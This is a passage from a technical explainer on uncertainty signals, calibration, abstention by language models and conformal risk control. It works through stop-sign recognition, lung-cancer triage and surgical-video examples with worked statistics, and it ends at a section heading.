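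The probe has to learn from well-chosen examples of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues marked the moment when each failed attempt went wrong and trained only on the steps before it. The probe is meant to recognise an attempt that is about to fail, whereas activity from after a robot has dropped a cup shows what an attempt looks like once it has failed. On tasks that were not in the training data, their probe improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. The drawback is the labelling, since their dataset contains 3,180 annotated attempts. A threshold set on familiar tasks may also fail on new ones. The intended limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of runs on unseen tasks, compared with 0% to 21% for other methods.

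### Calibration and ranking

Developers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the outputs into bins by confidence score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right, and average the differences:

ECE = Σ over bins (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |share correct − average score|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of outputs in the bin and *n* is the total.

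A threshold relies on the signal scoring incorrect outputs lower than correct ones. The usual measure of this ranking, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is perfect.

Scores can be well calibrated without ranking outputs usefully, and the reverse is also possible. Recogniser A was perfectly calibrated, but it gave every image 99.9%, so its scores could not rank its outputs. Another recogniser that is right on 95% of images might give 60% to every right output and 59% to every wrong one. Its scores would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 59.5% would catch every error.

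Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a real case of poor calibration with some ability to rank. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 100 open conjectures in geometry and state its chance of resolving each one. The stated chances averaged 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3%. The calibration error of 0.513 almost equals the difference between those two figures, so the stated chances must have been too high across the whole range. Still, they tended to be higher for the conjectures it resolved.

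Temperature scaling is the most common repair for poor calibration. Developers divide every logit by the same number *T*, which they choose using labelled data:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ / *T*).

With *T* = 2, the recogniser's score for logits of 4 and 0 falls from 98.2% to 88.1%. For another image with logits of 3 and 0, it falls from 95.3% to 81.8%. The second image still scores lower than the first. With two classes the order cannot change, so a component that rejects its least confident 20% rejects the same images as before. With more classes some outputs can change places, but Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that the effect on ranking is small. Other repairs can harm the ranking. Histogram binning, for example, gives every output in a bin the same score, so the choice among tied outputs is effectively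 random.

The need for calibration depends on how the engineer sets the threshold. In 1957 C. K. Chow derived a rule for when a machine that reads printed characters should abstain, based on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. If an abstention is a twentieth as bad, the machine should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 95%. This rule requires calibrated scores, but an engineer who sets the threshold by counting undetected failures on test images needs only scores that rank predictions well.

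### Moving the threshold

Suppose a recogniser processes 1,000 images that each contain a stop sign and misses the sign in 50 of them. An engineer then rejects outputs that score below a threshold. The table shows what happens in this invented example as the threshold rises.

| Outputs rejected | Errors among them | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Undetected failures, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
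| 0 | 0 | 50 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 24 | 26 | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 37 | 13 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 200 | 46 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 49 | 1 | 0.17% | 0.1% |
| 900 | 49 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The risk curve plots selective risk against the acceptance rate. A useless score would produce a flat line, because rejecting outputs at random would leave the selective risk at 5%. Rejecting 200 outputs at random would remove only about 10 of the 50 errors, while rejecting 200 using this score removes 46.

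After 200 rejections, the 4 remaining errors are 0.5% of the 800 accepted outputs and 0.4% of all 1,000 stop signs. The safety target applies to the 0.4%. The 0.5%, called the selective risk, is more useful to someone deciding how far to rely on an accepted output.

In the last row, one missed sign has such a high score that rejecting another 500 outputs doesn't remove it. The selective risk rises from 0.17% to 1.0% because fewer outputs remain, but the car is no more likely to miss a sign without warning. Raising the threshold can never add undetected failures, so the engineer can choose the lowest threshold that meets the target and keep the acceptance rate as high as possible.

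One failure in 1,000 images is weak evidence that the threshold rejecting 400 outputs meets the target of 0.2%. The observed failure rate is 0.1%, but the binomial upper bound at 99.99% confidence is about 1.2%, six times the target. This threshold also means using a fallback at four stop signs in ten. The engineer chose the threshold using these images, so the final measurement needs a larger set of new ones.

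### How far a real signal falls short

A perfect ranking would reject all 50 errors before any right output. If *a* is the accuracy on all inputs, the best possible accuracy at an acceptance rate *r* is

1 when *r* ≤ *a*, and *a* / *r* when *r* > *a*.

In the example, *a* is 0.95, so a perfect ranking would leave no errors after 50 rejections. The real score leaves 26 errors among the 950 accepted predictions. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference in accuracy between the perfect ranking and the real one the selective-classification gap. The gap is 2.7 percentage points after 50 rejections and 0.5 after 200. Averaging it over all acceptance rates gives a single figure for comparing signals.

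Rabanser made this comparison on a set of small photographs in 100 categories. For a small network with softmax scores, the average gap was 0.086. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but only reduced the gap to 0.085. An ensemble of five such networks reduced the gap to 0.065. The networks' predictions differ most on difficult images, so averaging them changes the order of the outputs.

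Using a better network can reduce the gap more than changing the score. A larger standard network with plain softmax scores had a gap of 0.033, about half that of the ensemble of small networks. Temperature scaling again did not change the gap, while an ensemble of the larger networks reduced it to 0.026.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources, and ranking is only one of them. Some images are ambiguous to any observer, for example when a lorry hides the place where a sign might stand. The network may be too simple for the task, or the test set too small to place the threshold accurately. The fifth source covers imperfect training and changes in conditions since the data were collected. The sources interact, so it is hard to say exactly how much each contributes. Rabanser and Papernot suggest testing the ranking by training a second model to predict which outputs are wrong.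 If the second model finds the errors better than the original score does, the score leaves useful information unused.

The measure counts all errors equally, and the paper leaves errors with different consequences to future work. A score could rank all errors well mainly because it catches billboards that the recogniser mistook for stop signs, so a developer of the stop-sign recogniser should draw the curve for missed signs alone.

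### Calibrating a language model by agreement

Checking whether a model's answers agree takes extra compute on every question, and checking correctness requires labelled answers. Zollo and colleagues avoid both once the model is in use. They first generate two answers to each of several hundred unlabelled questions and record whether the two match. A single match or mismatch is weak evidence about one question, but the share of matches among answers with similar token probabilities estimates how repeatable such answers are. They fit a rising step function from token probability to this share. In use, the model generates one answer, and the function converts that answer's token probability into a calibrated score.

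In another version, a probe learns to predict agreement from the model's internal activity, and its score is then calibrated on a separate set of questions. Zollo and colleagues tested both versions on nine open reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics and general questions. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and question set.

| Signal | Responses per question in use | Calibration error | AUROC |
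|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Token probability, calibrated by agreement | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Probe, trained and calibrated by agreement | 1 | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | about 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Calibrating the token probability cut its calibration error by about two-thirds but did not improve its ranking of answers, just as with temperature scaling for images. The probe ranked answers better because it used new information. Agreement among 100 samples ranked them best by a wide margin, which suggests that any single response lacks much of the useful information.

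The method calibrates scores to agreement, which is only a proxy for correctness. If a model repeats a wrong answer, the calibrated score will be high. The conversion can also fail to carry over to new questions. When Zollo and colleagues calibrated the token probability on one set of mathematics problems and applied the conversion to another, the average calibration error was 0.140, higher than the 0.101 for the raw token probability.

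### Whether language models abstain when they should

A language model can also abstain on its own by replying that it doesn't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested this on 20 datasets of questions, many of which have no good answer because they omit a necessary fact or rest on a false assumption. Each dataset also contains answerable questions, so a model can't do well by abstaining every time (*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 2026). The benchmark measures recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were justified.

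Even the best models of mid-2025 did poorly on most of the datasets. Larger models were no better at abstaining, and extra reasoning training improved accuracy but made abstention worse. Small differences between models mean little, however, because another language model judges the replies. *TIAR* (2026) reports that this judge agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the internal activity of reasoning models differs between solvable and unsolvable problems, even though the models often answer the unsolvable ones. This is a reason to try a probe of that activity as the abstention signal where the written reply is unreliable.

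*PhantomBench* (2026) uses questions about concepts that don't exist. It found that a model's behaviour on these questions is a good predictor of its behaviour on questions about rare but real concepts. This is useful because testers can invent as many concepts as they need.

In a safety-critical system, a model also has to abstain on answerable questions that it would get wrong. Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Most score both abstentions and wrong answers as zero, so guessing can only raise a model's score. They tested a simple agreement check on 4,326 factual questions, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With GPT-5, the check reduced wrong answers from 44% to 14% but also reduced right answers from 49% to 42%, so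 the safer system would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

They also told four leading models of late 2025 how their answers would be scored. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention *t* points, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above *t*. The models abstained more often as *t* rose, but not often enough. At *t* = 0.75 and *t* = 0.9, all four scored less than they would have by abstaining on every question.

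Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined why such instructions fail, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At *t* = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so abstention depended on the wording, not the threshold. When the models had to answer every question, they were right on 35% to 61%, so abstaining on 91% withheld most of their right answers.

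Giving the models a better estimate of their chance of being right would not have been enough to make them follow the threshold. Moon put that probability in the prompt, next to a proposed answer and the scoring rule. The average response was still only 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Moon's models were small, and the larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold to some extent.

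The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model, in ordinary software. Moon showed each model its own answer in a new conversation, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of "yes". After Moon calibrated these probabilities on labelled questions, the software accepted an answer only if its calibrated probability was above *t*, so raising *t* could never increase the acceptance rate. At *t* = 0.5, the external threshold did clearly better than the instruction to abstain. But the scores still have to be calibrated for the questions in use. When Moon calibrated them on one question set and tested them on another, the external threshold did worse than the instruction at *t* = 0.75.

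### Choosing between the signals

For the stop-sign recogniser, the softmax score is a sensible starting point because it takes almost no extra computation. An ensemble is worth the added computation if the car's computer can run it fast enough and it catches more of the missed signs than the softmax score does. Distance in feature space can be added as a second flag for unfamiliar images, which may still have high softmax scores. For a language model available only through a text interface, agreement between samples is the strongest signal tested here, with separate software applying the threshold.

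| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | Class scores | Almost none | Often too high on ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs |
| Ensemble | Training data and the means to train | Several trainings, and several runs per output | The networks may all make the same mistake |
| Dropout sampling | A network with dropout that can stay on in use | One training, many runs per output | Too slow for some real-time uses, and every run shares one network's training |
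| Distance in feature space | Internal features and a reference set | One run plus a comparison | Familiar inputs can still get wrong answers |
| Token probability | Probabilities of the tokens | Almost none | Often too high, and affected by wording |
| Stated confidence | Text only | Usually one more response | Can cluster near 100%, which leaves little to rank |
| Agreement between samples | Text only | From two responses to a hundred or more | Repeated mistakes get high scores |
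| Probe on internal activity | Internal activity, plus examples of failure or records of agreement | Collecting the examples, then very little per output | May not carry over to new tasks |

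## Attaching a statistical guarantee to the signal

A threshold picked by counting errors on test images may not work as well on future images. Conformal prediction and risk control use labelled examples to turn a confidence score into a signal with a guaranteed error rate. They need no assumptions about how the network works, but the guarantee applies to a population of cases, and choosing the wrong population can hide the errors that matter most.

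### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, returns a set of possible answers. The method's coverage is how often this set contains the right answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. This version requires a calibration set of labelled examples that the network did not see in training.

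Suppose a network classifies road signs and the engineer wants 80% coverage, so the permitted miss rate α is 0.2. Nine calibration images are enough to show the steps.

1. For each calibration image, subtract the probability that the network gave to the right answer from 1. The result, called the conformal score, is high when the network was badly wrong. Suppose the nine scores in order are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90.
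2. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of calibration images. Here *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. Use the *k*th smallest score as the threshold. The eighth smallest is 0.65.
4. For a new image, include every sign type with a conformal score of at most 0.65, which means a probability of at least 35%.

If the network gives a new image 50% for "stop", 40% for "no entry" and 10% for "give way", the set contains "stop" and "no entry". If it gives 97% for "stop", the set contains only "stop". If it gives three types about 33% each, the set is empty, which is also a warning.

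The guarantee follows from exchangeability. If the new image is exchangeable with the nine calibration images, the conformal score of its right answer is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the set contains the right answer. If no scores tie, coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

This argument works for any network, but a bad one produces large or uninformative sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the guaranteed coverage. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal. The score in the example gives the smallest sets on average, but its coverage tends to be too low for hard groups of images and too high for easy ones. An alternative adds classes from the most to the least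 likely until their total probability passes a threshold, which helps even out the coverage.

The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only nine images, about one calibration set in five would produce a system with coverage below 70%. With 500 images and a target of 90%, the finished system's coverage would usually be between 87% and 93%. An engineer who needs assurance about the particular system in the car must also specify a confidence level.

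### Choosing a threshold at a stated confidence level

Risk control provides that assurance. The engineer chooses an error rate to limit, the limit α, and a confidence level 1 − δ. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, define the goal as

P(*R*(λ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where λ is the threshold that the procedure selects and *R*(λ) is the true error rate at that threshold. The probability refers to the random draw of calibration data. Geifman and El-Yaniv had proposed an earlier method for selective risk, the error rate among accepted outputs, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

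The easiest case is an error rate that can only fall as the threshold becomes stricter, such as the rate of undetected failures. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) describes a method for this case that calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold. It then selects the loosest threshold where the bound is below the limit both there and at every stricter threshold. The calibration data must come from the same distribution as the cases in use, but the training data need not. A manufacturer can buy a network trained elsewhere and calibrate it on data from the roads where it will be used.

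Selective risk, by contrast, can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. *Learn then Test* handles such error rates by testing each threshold separately. For each one, it starts from the hypothesis that the error rate is above α and calculates a p-value. For simple error counts, this is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the rate were exactly α. If only one threshold is tested, a p-value of δ or less is enough to approve it.

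Testing many thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. Another option is to order the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, test each in turn at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. This procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if it approves the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ.

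The stop-sign target is 0.002 at 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 images that each contain a stop sign, a threshold passes if it leaves no more than 149 undetected failures. If the engineer tests thresholds of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 in that order, and they leave 60, 95, 140 and 170 undetected failures, the procedure approves the first three. The engineer uses 0.90 because it has the highest acceptance rate of the three, and has used the same images to choose the threshold and to certify it. If the engineer had instead divided δ among 100 candidate thresholds, the limit would have dropped to about 136 undetected failures, and 0.90 would have failed.

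When the limit is on selective risk, the strictest threshold may accept so few outputs that even having no errors among them is too little evidence that the threshold meets the limit. A procedure that starts there then stops immediately, without approving any threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points in the order and dividing δ among them. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead uses the loosest threshold that meets the limit on the calibration data. Its guarantee depends on how stable this choice is when the data change slightly.

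A threshold can also pass while accepting hardly any outputs. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), existing methods maximise or report the acceptance rate but don't jointly guarantee a minimum acceptance rate and a limit on selective risk. The paper therefore proposes a requirement that covers both at a stated confidence level.

### Why no method can guarantee every input

Coverage of 95% can leave some people with no protection. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25. Each patient would prefer a 95% chance of a correct prediction for someone with their age, history and symptoms.

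Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every input without assumptions about the data. If the inputs vary continuously and the outcome can be any number, a method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derived this result from classical statistics, along with a version for a finite number of possible outcomes.

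To illustrate the finite version, suppose there are ten types of road sign and a method guarantees 90% coverage for every possible image. One image is a clear photograph of a stop sign. Suppose also that there is a second world, identical to ours except that all ten types are equally likely to be correct for this exact image.

If images vary continuously, the chance that the calibration data include this exact image is zero. The data therefore look the same in both worlds, so the method must treat the image the same way in both. In the second world, where the type is chosen at random, a set must contain nine of the ten types on average to have a 90% chance of including the right one. The set must be just as large in our world, even though the photograph is clear. Tibshirani and colleagues compare this with a trivial method that ignores the image, returning all ten types 90% of the time and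 an empty set otherwise, and whose sets are no larger on average.

The number of images a digital camera can produce is finite, but so large that a calibration set will almost never contain a given new image. To learn anything about a new image, a method has to assume that similar images have similar answers. Stronger assumptions make guarantees for individual inputs possible. For example, the textbook prediction interval is valid at every input if the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed errors, but nobody can justify such a simple model for photographs of a street.

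Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One way to meet it is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. The intervals are then wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients, and so for at most 5% of any group that large. But the intervals would be very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. The guarantee is too broad because it applies to every group of that size, however it is defined, even one made up largely of patients whose intervals are wrong.

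### Guarantees for chosen classes, groups and shifts

Useful guarantees become possible once the engineer specifies the groups in advance. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) describes several approaches, the simplest of which is to divide the inputs into separate bins and run conformal prediction in each one. For example, an engineer could calibrate foggy images separately from clear ones. Every bin needs enough calibration data, so dividing a small dataset finely produces prediction sets too large to be useful.

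Class-by-class calibration sets a separate threshold for each possible answer. The threshold for "stop sign" is calculated only from calibration images that contain a stop sign. With 99% coverage for that class, the prediction set would include "stop sign" for 99% of images that contain one, however rare those images are. The method doesn't require the right answer during use, because the system compares each possible answer with the threshold for that answer.

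Real groups often overlap, as fog and dusk do. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method that covers any finite list of groups, including overlapping ones. Coverage in each group *G* is between

1 − α and 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((*n* + 1) × P(*G*)),

where P(*G*) is the group's share of the population. With ten groups, 10,000 calibration images and a target of 90%, a group that makes up 5% of images would have coverage between 90% and 92%. With only 1,000 images, the upper limit for the same group would be above 100%. It would still have at least 90% coverage, but its sets could be much larger than necessary.

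The same method can guarantee coverage for a chosen family of shifts in the inputs. For example, if an engineer includes every mixture of foggy and clear images, coverage holds whether fog becomes twice as common or disappears. The guarantee assumes that the relationship between images and correct answers stays the same. For a much broader family of shifts, Gibbs and colleagues cannot guarantee the target coverage, but they can estimate the coverage their method will achieve.

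Lee and Ren instead limit the root mean square of the miss rates in the neighbourhoods around each input, which gives extra weight to the worst neighbourhoods. If the root mean square is at most 10%, no more than a quarter of neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of 20% or higher. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the shape of the data, but some inputs may still be in a neighbourhood with a high miss rate.

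### Few errors overall, or few among accepted outputs

Once a system can abstain, "at most 2% errors" can mean two things. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, define a limit for each. Let *L* be the loss from accepting an output, from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst error, and let ψ be 1 if the system accepts the output and 0 if it abstains. The marginal deployment risk is the expected loss per case, counting abstentions as zero:

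MDR = E[*L*ψ].

The selective deployment risk is the expected average loss per accepted output in a batch of *m* cases:

SDR = E[(Σ *L*ⱼψⱼ) / max(1, Σ ψⱼ)].

For a large batch, this is close to the selective risk. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans and sets a limit of 2%. One system accepts 20 of its own reports, and 10 of them are wrong. Its errors are 1% of all cases, so it meets the limit on marginal risk, but half of the reports doctors receive are wrong. Another system accepts 900 reports, and 18 of them are wrong. Its errors are 1.8% of all cases and 2% of accepted reports, so it meets the limit on both marginal and selective risk.

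Bai and Jin recommend the marginal version when the budget for total harm or cost is fixed. In drug discovery, it limits the total spending on compounds that turn out not to work. The selective version limits the average waste per chosen compound and is the better choice when people will rely on each accepted output.

Bai and Jin enforce the marginal limit by using the calibration data to calculate a risk-adjusted e-value for each new case, which is a non-negative number *V* such that E[*LV*] ≤ 1. The system accepts the output if *V* ≥ 1/α. Every accepted output therefore has α*V* ≥ 1, so *L*ψ ≤ α*LV*, and the expected loss is at most α. They also use e-values to enforce the selective limit, but consider the new cases as a batch. Both guarantees require only exchangeability and hold on average over calibration sets, without a separate confidence level.

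Some safety targets use another denominator. The stop-sign target caps missed signs as a share of all stop signs, so neither limit enforces it if most images contain no sign.

### Releasing lung-cancer patients without review

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that decides which lung-cancer patients need a doctor's attention. A model produces a score to predict whether each patient will die within two years (the "event"), and conformal prediction turns that score into a set of possible outcomes. The system releases the patient without review if the set contains only "no event", flags the patient as urgent if it contains only "event", and defers to a person if it contains both or neither. The dangerous error is releasing a patient who then dies within two years.

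Ordinary conformal prediction pools all patients and guarantees coverage of 1 − α across them. Let π be the share of patients who have the event and *C* the coverage among those patients. Coverage among the other patients can't exceed 1, so

1 − α ≤ π*C* + (1 − π), and therefore *C* ≥ 1 − α/π.

In this study α was 0.10 and π was 0.228, so the guaranteed coverage for event patients was only 56.1%. If the errors allowed on 10% of all patients all fell among event patients, they would affect 44% of that group. When π is no larger than α, the guarantee disappears. If 1% of road images contain a stop sign, a system could leave "stop sign" out of every set and still have 99% coverage.

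The model was developed on one group of patients and tested on another with fewer deaths, so Li and colleagues adjusted its predictions to make their average match the death rate in a small labelled sample. They randomly divided the 123 patients into 31 for this correction, 31 for calibration and 61 for evaluation, and repeated the process 200 times. The table gives the average results for a model based on clinical data.

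| Rule | Patients sent to review | Event patients released | Event rate among released patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, before correction | 100% | 0% | none released |
| Pooled, after correction | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
| Class by class | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |

The correction more than halved the reviewing work and barely changed overall coverage, which went from 91.7% to 91.0%, but coverage among event patients fell from 100% to 61.0%. Out of 1,000 similar patients, 228 would have the event, and the system would release about 89 of them. Those 89 are 9% of all patients, about 15% of released patients and 39% of event patients. The first figure alone would suggest that the system was meeting its 10% limit.

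The pooled rule can fail event patients with or without the correction, because its threshold depends mostly on the larger number of patients without the event. With a second model, based on features of the scans, the rule released 41% of event patients both before and after the correction.

Class-by-class calibration protected the event patients, but only by sending nearly everyone to review. With *n* event patients in the calibration set, the threshold is the score in position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up. For eight event patients this is position 9, but there are only eight scores. The method then includes "event" in every prediction set, so it can't release anyone. It needs at least nine event patients, but a calibration set of 31 patients contained only 7.1 on average, and 77% of the random splits had eight or fewer.

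A larger calibration set helped only a little. With 61 calibration patients, just 1% of splits had too few deaths, but the system still sent 85% of patients to review. One reason is that when the calibration set includes 9 to 18 patients who died, the formula always sets the threshold at the highest conformal score among them, which belongs to the patient the model considered least likely to die. Using more patients for calibration also left only 31 for evaluation. The same 28 deaths had to be used for correction, calibration and evaluation, and changing the threshold could not make up for having so few.

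These percentages are specific to a small, retrospective study. Li and colleagues started with 211 patients and excluded those with missing data or an unknown two-year outcome. The 200 splits reuse the same 123 people, so they show how sensitive the results are to the split, not how the system would perform at another hospital. The floor of 1 − α/π and the minimum of nine events don't depend on the cohort's details, and a hospital can calculate both before it collects any data.

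### Confirming a safe view during surgery

A larger study found a similar problem in a group that nobody can identify while the system is running. Guidelines require surgeons to get a clear view of certain structures, called the critical view of safety, before removing a gallbladder, so that they don't cut the bile duct by mistake. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied an AI system that analyzes the 90 seconds of video before the surgeon places the first clip, then either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to keep checking.

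Three experts had rated each video, and a video counted as sufficient if a majority agreed that it met each of three criteria. Xiang and colleagues call an insufficient video disputed if exactly one expert thought it met all three. They calibrated the system on 700 videos, fixed the thresholds and analysis plan, and then tested it on 300 others.

The standard method limits false confirmations to 10% of insufficient videos on average. In the test it confirmed 25 of 238 (10.5%), which is close to the limit. But it confirmed 20.5% of the disputed videos (8 of 39), compared with 8.5% of those on which no expert had judged the view sufficient (17 of 199).

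The system gives high scores to videos that look convincing to experts, including some insufficient ones. A better recogniser rejects more of the clearly insufficient videos, so the threshold can be looser at the same average error rate, and the remaining errors are concentrated among the disputed videos. Disputed videos made up 27% of the insufficient videos in the calibration data. If the average false confirmation rate stays at 10%, cutting the rate for clear cases from 6% to 3% raises the rate for disputed cases from 21% to 29%.

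Xiang and colleagues proved that, under a simple model of how experts vote, the recogniser that best predicts the experts' judgement also makes the most false confirmations of disputed videos at a given average rate. The evidence from real recognisers is weaker. Among 11 versions, the more accurate ones tended to do worse on disputed videos, but the uncertainty range for this correlation included zero. In the final test, however, the less accurate of two recognisers made more false confirmations of disputed videos.

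Their remedy uses *Learn then Test* to set one threshold that meets several limits. False confirmations must be at most 10% overall, among disputed videos, and within large groups defined by country or equipment vendor. The system must also confirm no more than 10% of sufficient videos before the view is visible. The procedure starts with a strict threshold and loosens it until one of the limits fails its test at 90% confidence. Disputed videos need to be identified only during calibration, and the same threshold then applies to every patient.

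| Result on the test videos | Standard threshold | Certified threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient videos confirmed | 25 of 238 | 7 of 238 |
| Disputed videos confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Sufficient videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 | 6 of 62 |
| Confirmations that were wrong | 25 of 54 | 7 of 15 |

The certified threshold protected the disputed group, but on-time confirmations fell from 35% to 10%. A third method, which ran conformal calibration separately for each group without a confidence level, also confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos and confirmed 11 of the 62 sufficient ones on time. However, when Xiang and colleagues repeated the calibration on resampled data, this method exceeded at least one limit in 32% of runs, compared with 1.6% for the certified threshold. In development, adding a confidence level to the overall limit alone barely helped the disputed group, so the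 main problem was averaging across groups.

The test does not prove that the certified threshold meets its limit. With 2 errors in 39 videos, the true error rate for disputed cases could be as high as 15%. The formal guarantee does not strictly apply, because videos from the same hospital are not independent and disputed cases were less common in the test data. When Xiang and colleagues left out one country or vendor at a time during calibration, the false confirmation rate for disputed videos in the omitted groups was still about 5%.

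Stricter limits would require many more disputed cases. The zero-failure formula for testing also gives the smallest group that the procedure can certify. At 90% confidence, the minimum is 22 cases for a limit of 10%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. The 135 disputed videos in the calibration data were therefore too few for a 1% limit. By the same formula, meeting the stop-sign target separately in fog, at dusk and on country roads would take at least 4,600 stop-sign images from each setting.

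The last row of the table shows why the choice between Bai and Jin's two limits matters. The certified threshold limits the share of insufficient videos that the system confirms, but a surgeon who sees a confirmation needs to know how often confirmations are right. Nearly half of the confirmations were wrong under both thresholds, partly because only 21% of the test videos were sufficient. Xiang and colleagues also tried to certify a limit on the share of confirmations that are wrong, but no threshold could guarantee that even 70% would be right. They suggest using the system only as a second check, in addition to the surgeon's own.

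## Checking the signal under distribution shift

Conformal prediction and risk control give guarantees for cases that resemble the calibration data. When conditions change after deployment, the failure rate can rise while the signal gets worse at flagging failures. Testers need to check the signal under each kind of change separately, because a signal that detects one kind may miss another.

### Four kinds of shift

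In an input shift, also called covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its correct answer. In a prevalence shift, some answers become more common, but the inputs for each answer look the same as before. A new class appears when the correct answer is not among those the network can give. Finally, the correct answer for the same input can change.

| Shift | Example | What can notice it | What can miss it |
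|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Snow partly covers the signs | Distance in feature space, or a test on a batch of inputs | A confidence score that stays high on bad images |
| Prevalence | A new district has five times as many stop signs | The share of "stop sign" reports in a batch | Any signal computed from one image |
| New class | The authorities introduce a new type of sign | Distance in feature space, if the features separate the new sign from the old ones | A softmax score, if the new sign resembles a known one |
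| Relation | A new treatment helps patients with the same scans live longer | Cases from use with known outcomes | Every signal computed from inputs alone |

A shift can also invalidate the tested failure rate, because that rate is an average over a particular mix of cases. In the earlier glare example, 1% of stop signs appear in glare, and the recogniser misses 10% of those and 0.1% of the others. Suppose the signal flags half of the misses in glare and 90% of the other misses. Undetected failures are then 0.06% of all stop signs, well below the target of 0.2%. If low winter sun raises the share of signs in glare to 5%, undetected failures rise to 0.26%. Neither the recogniser nor the signal has changed, but the miss rate has tripled and the share of misses that the signal flags has fallen from 70% to 56%.

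Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured this effect with multiple-choice science questions. They used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions to choose a threshold meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%, with 95% confidence. They then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models. Without the shift, the figures were 11% and 9%, still above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this excess to the small calibration set. Picking the loosest of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried would also raise the figures.

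Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions eliminated the violations for both models. One weakness of the experiment is that a question counted as hard when the model itself had low confidence in its answer. When a different model's scores defined difficulty, the single threshold still failed in 31% and 36% of trials. Separate thresholds therefore protect against a changing mix of groups, provided developers know the groups in advance.

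### What out-of-distribution detectors measure

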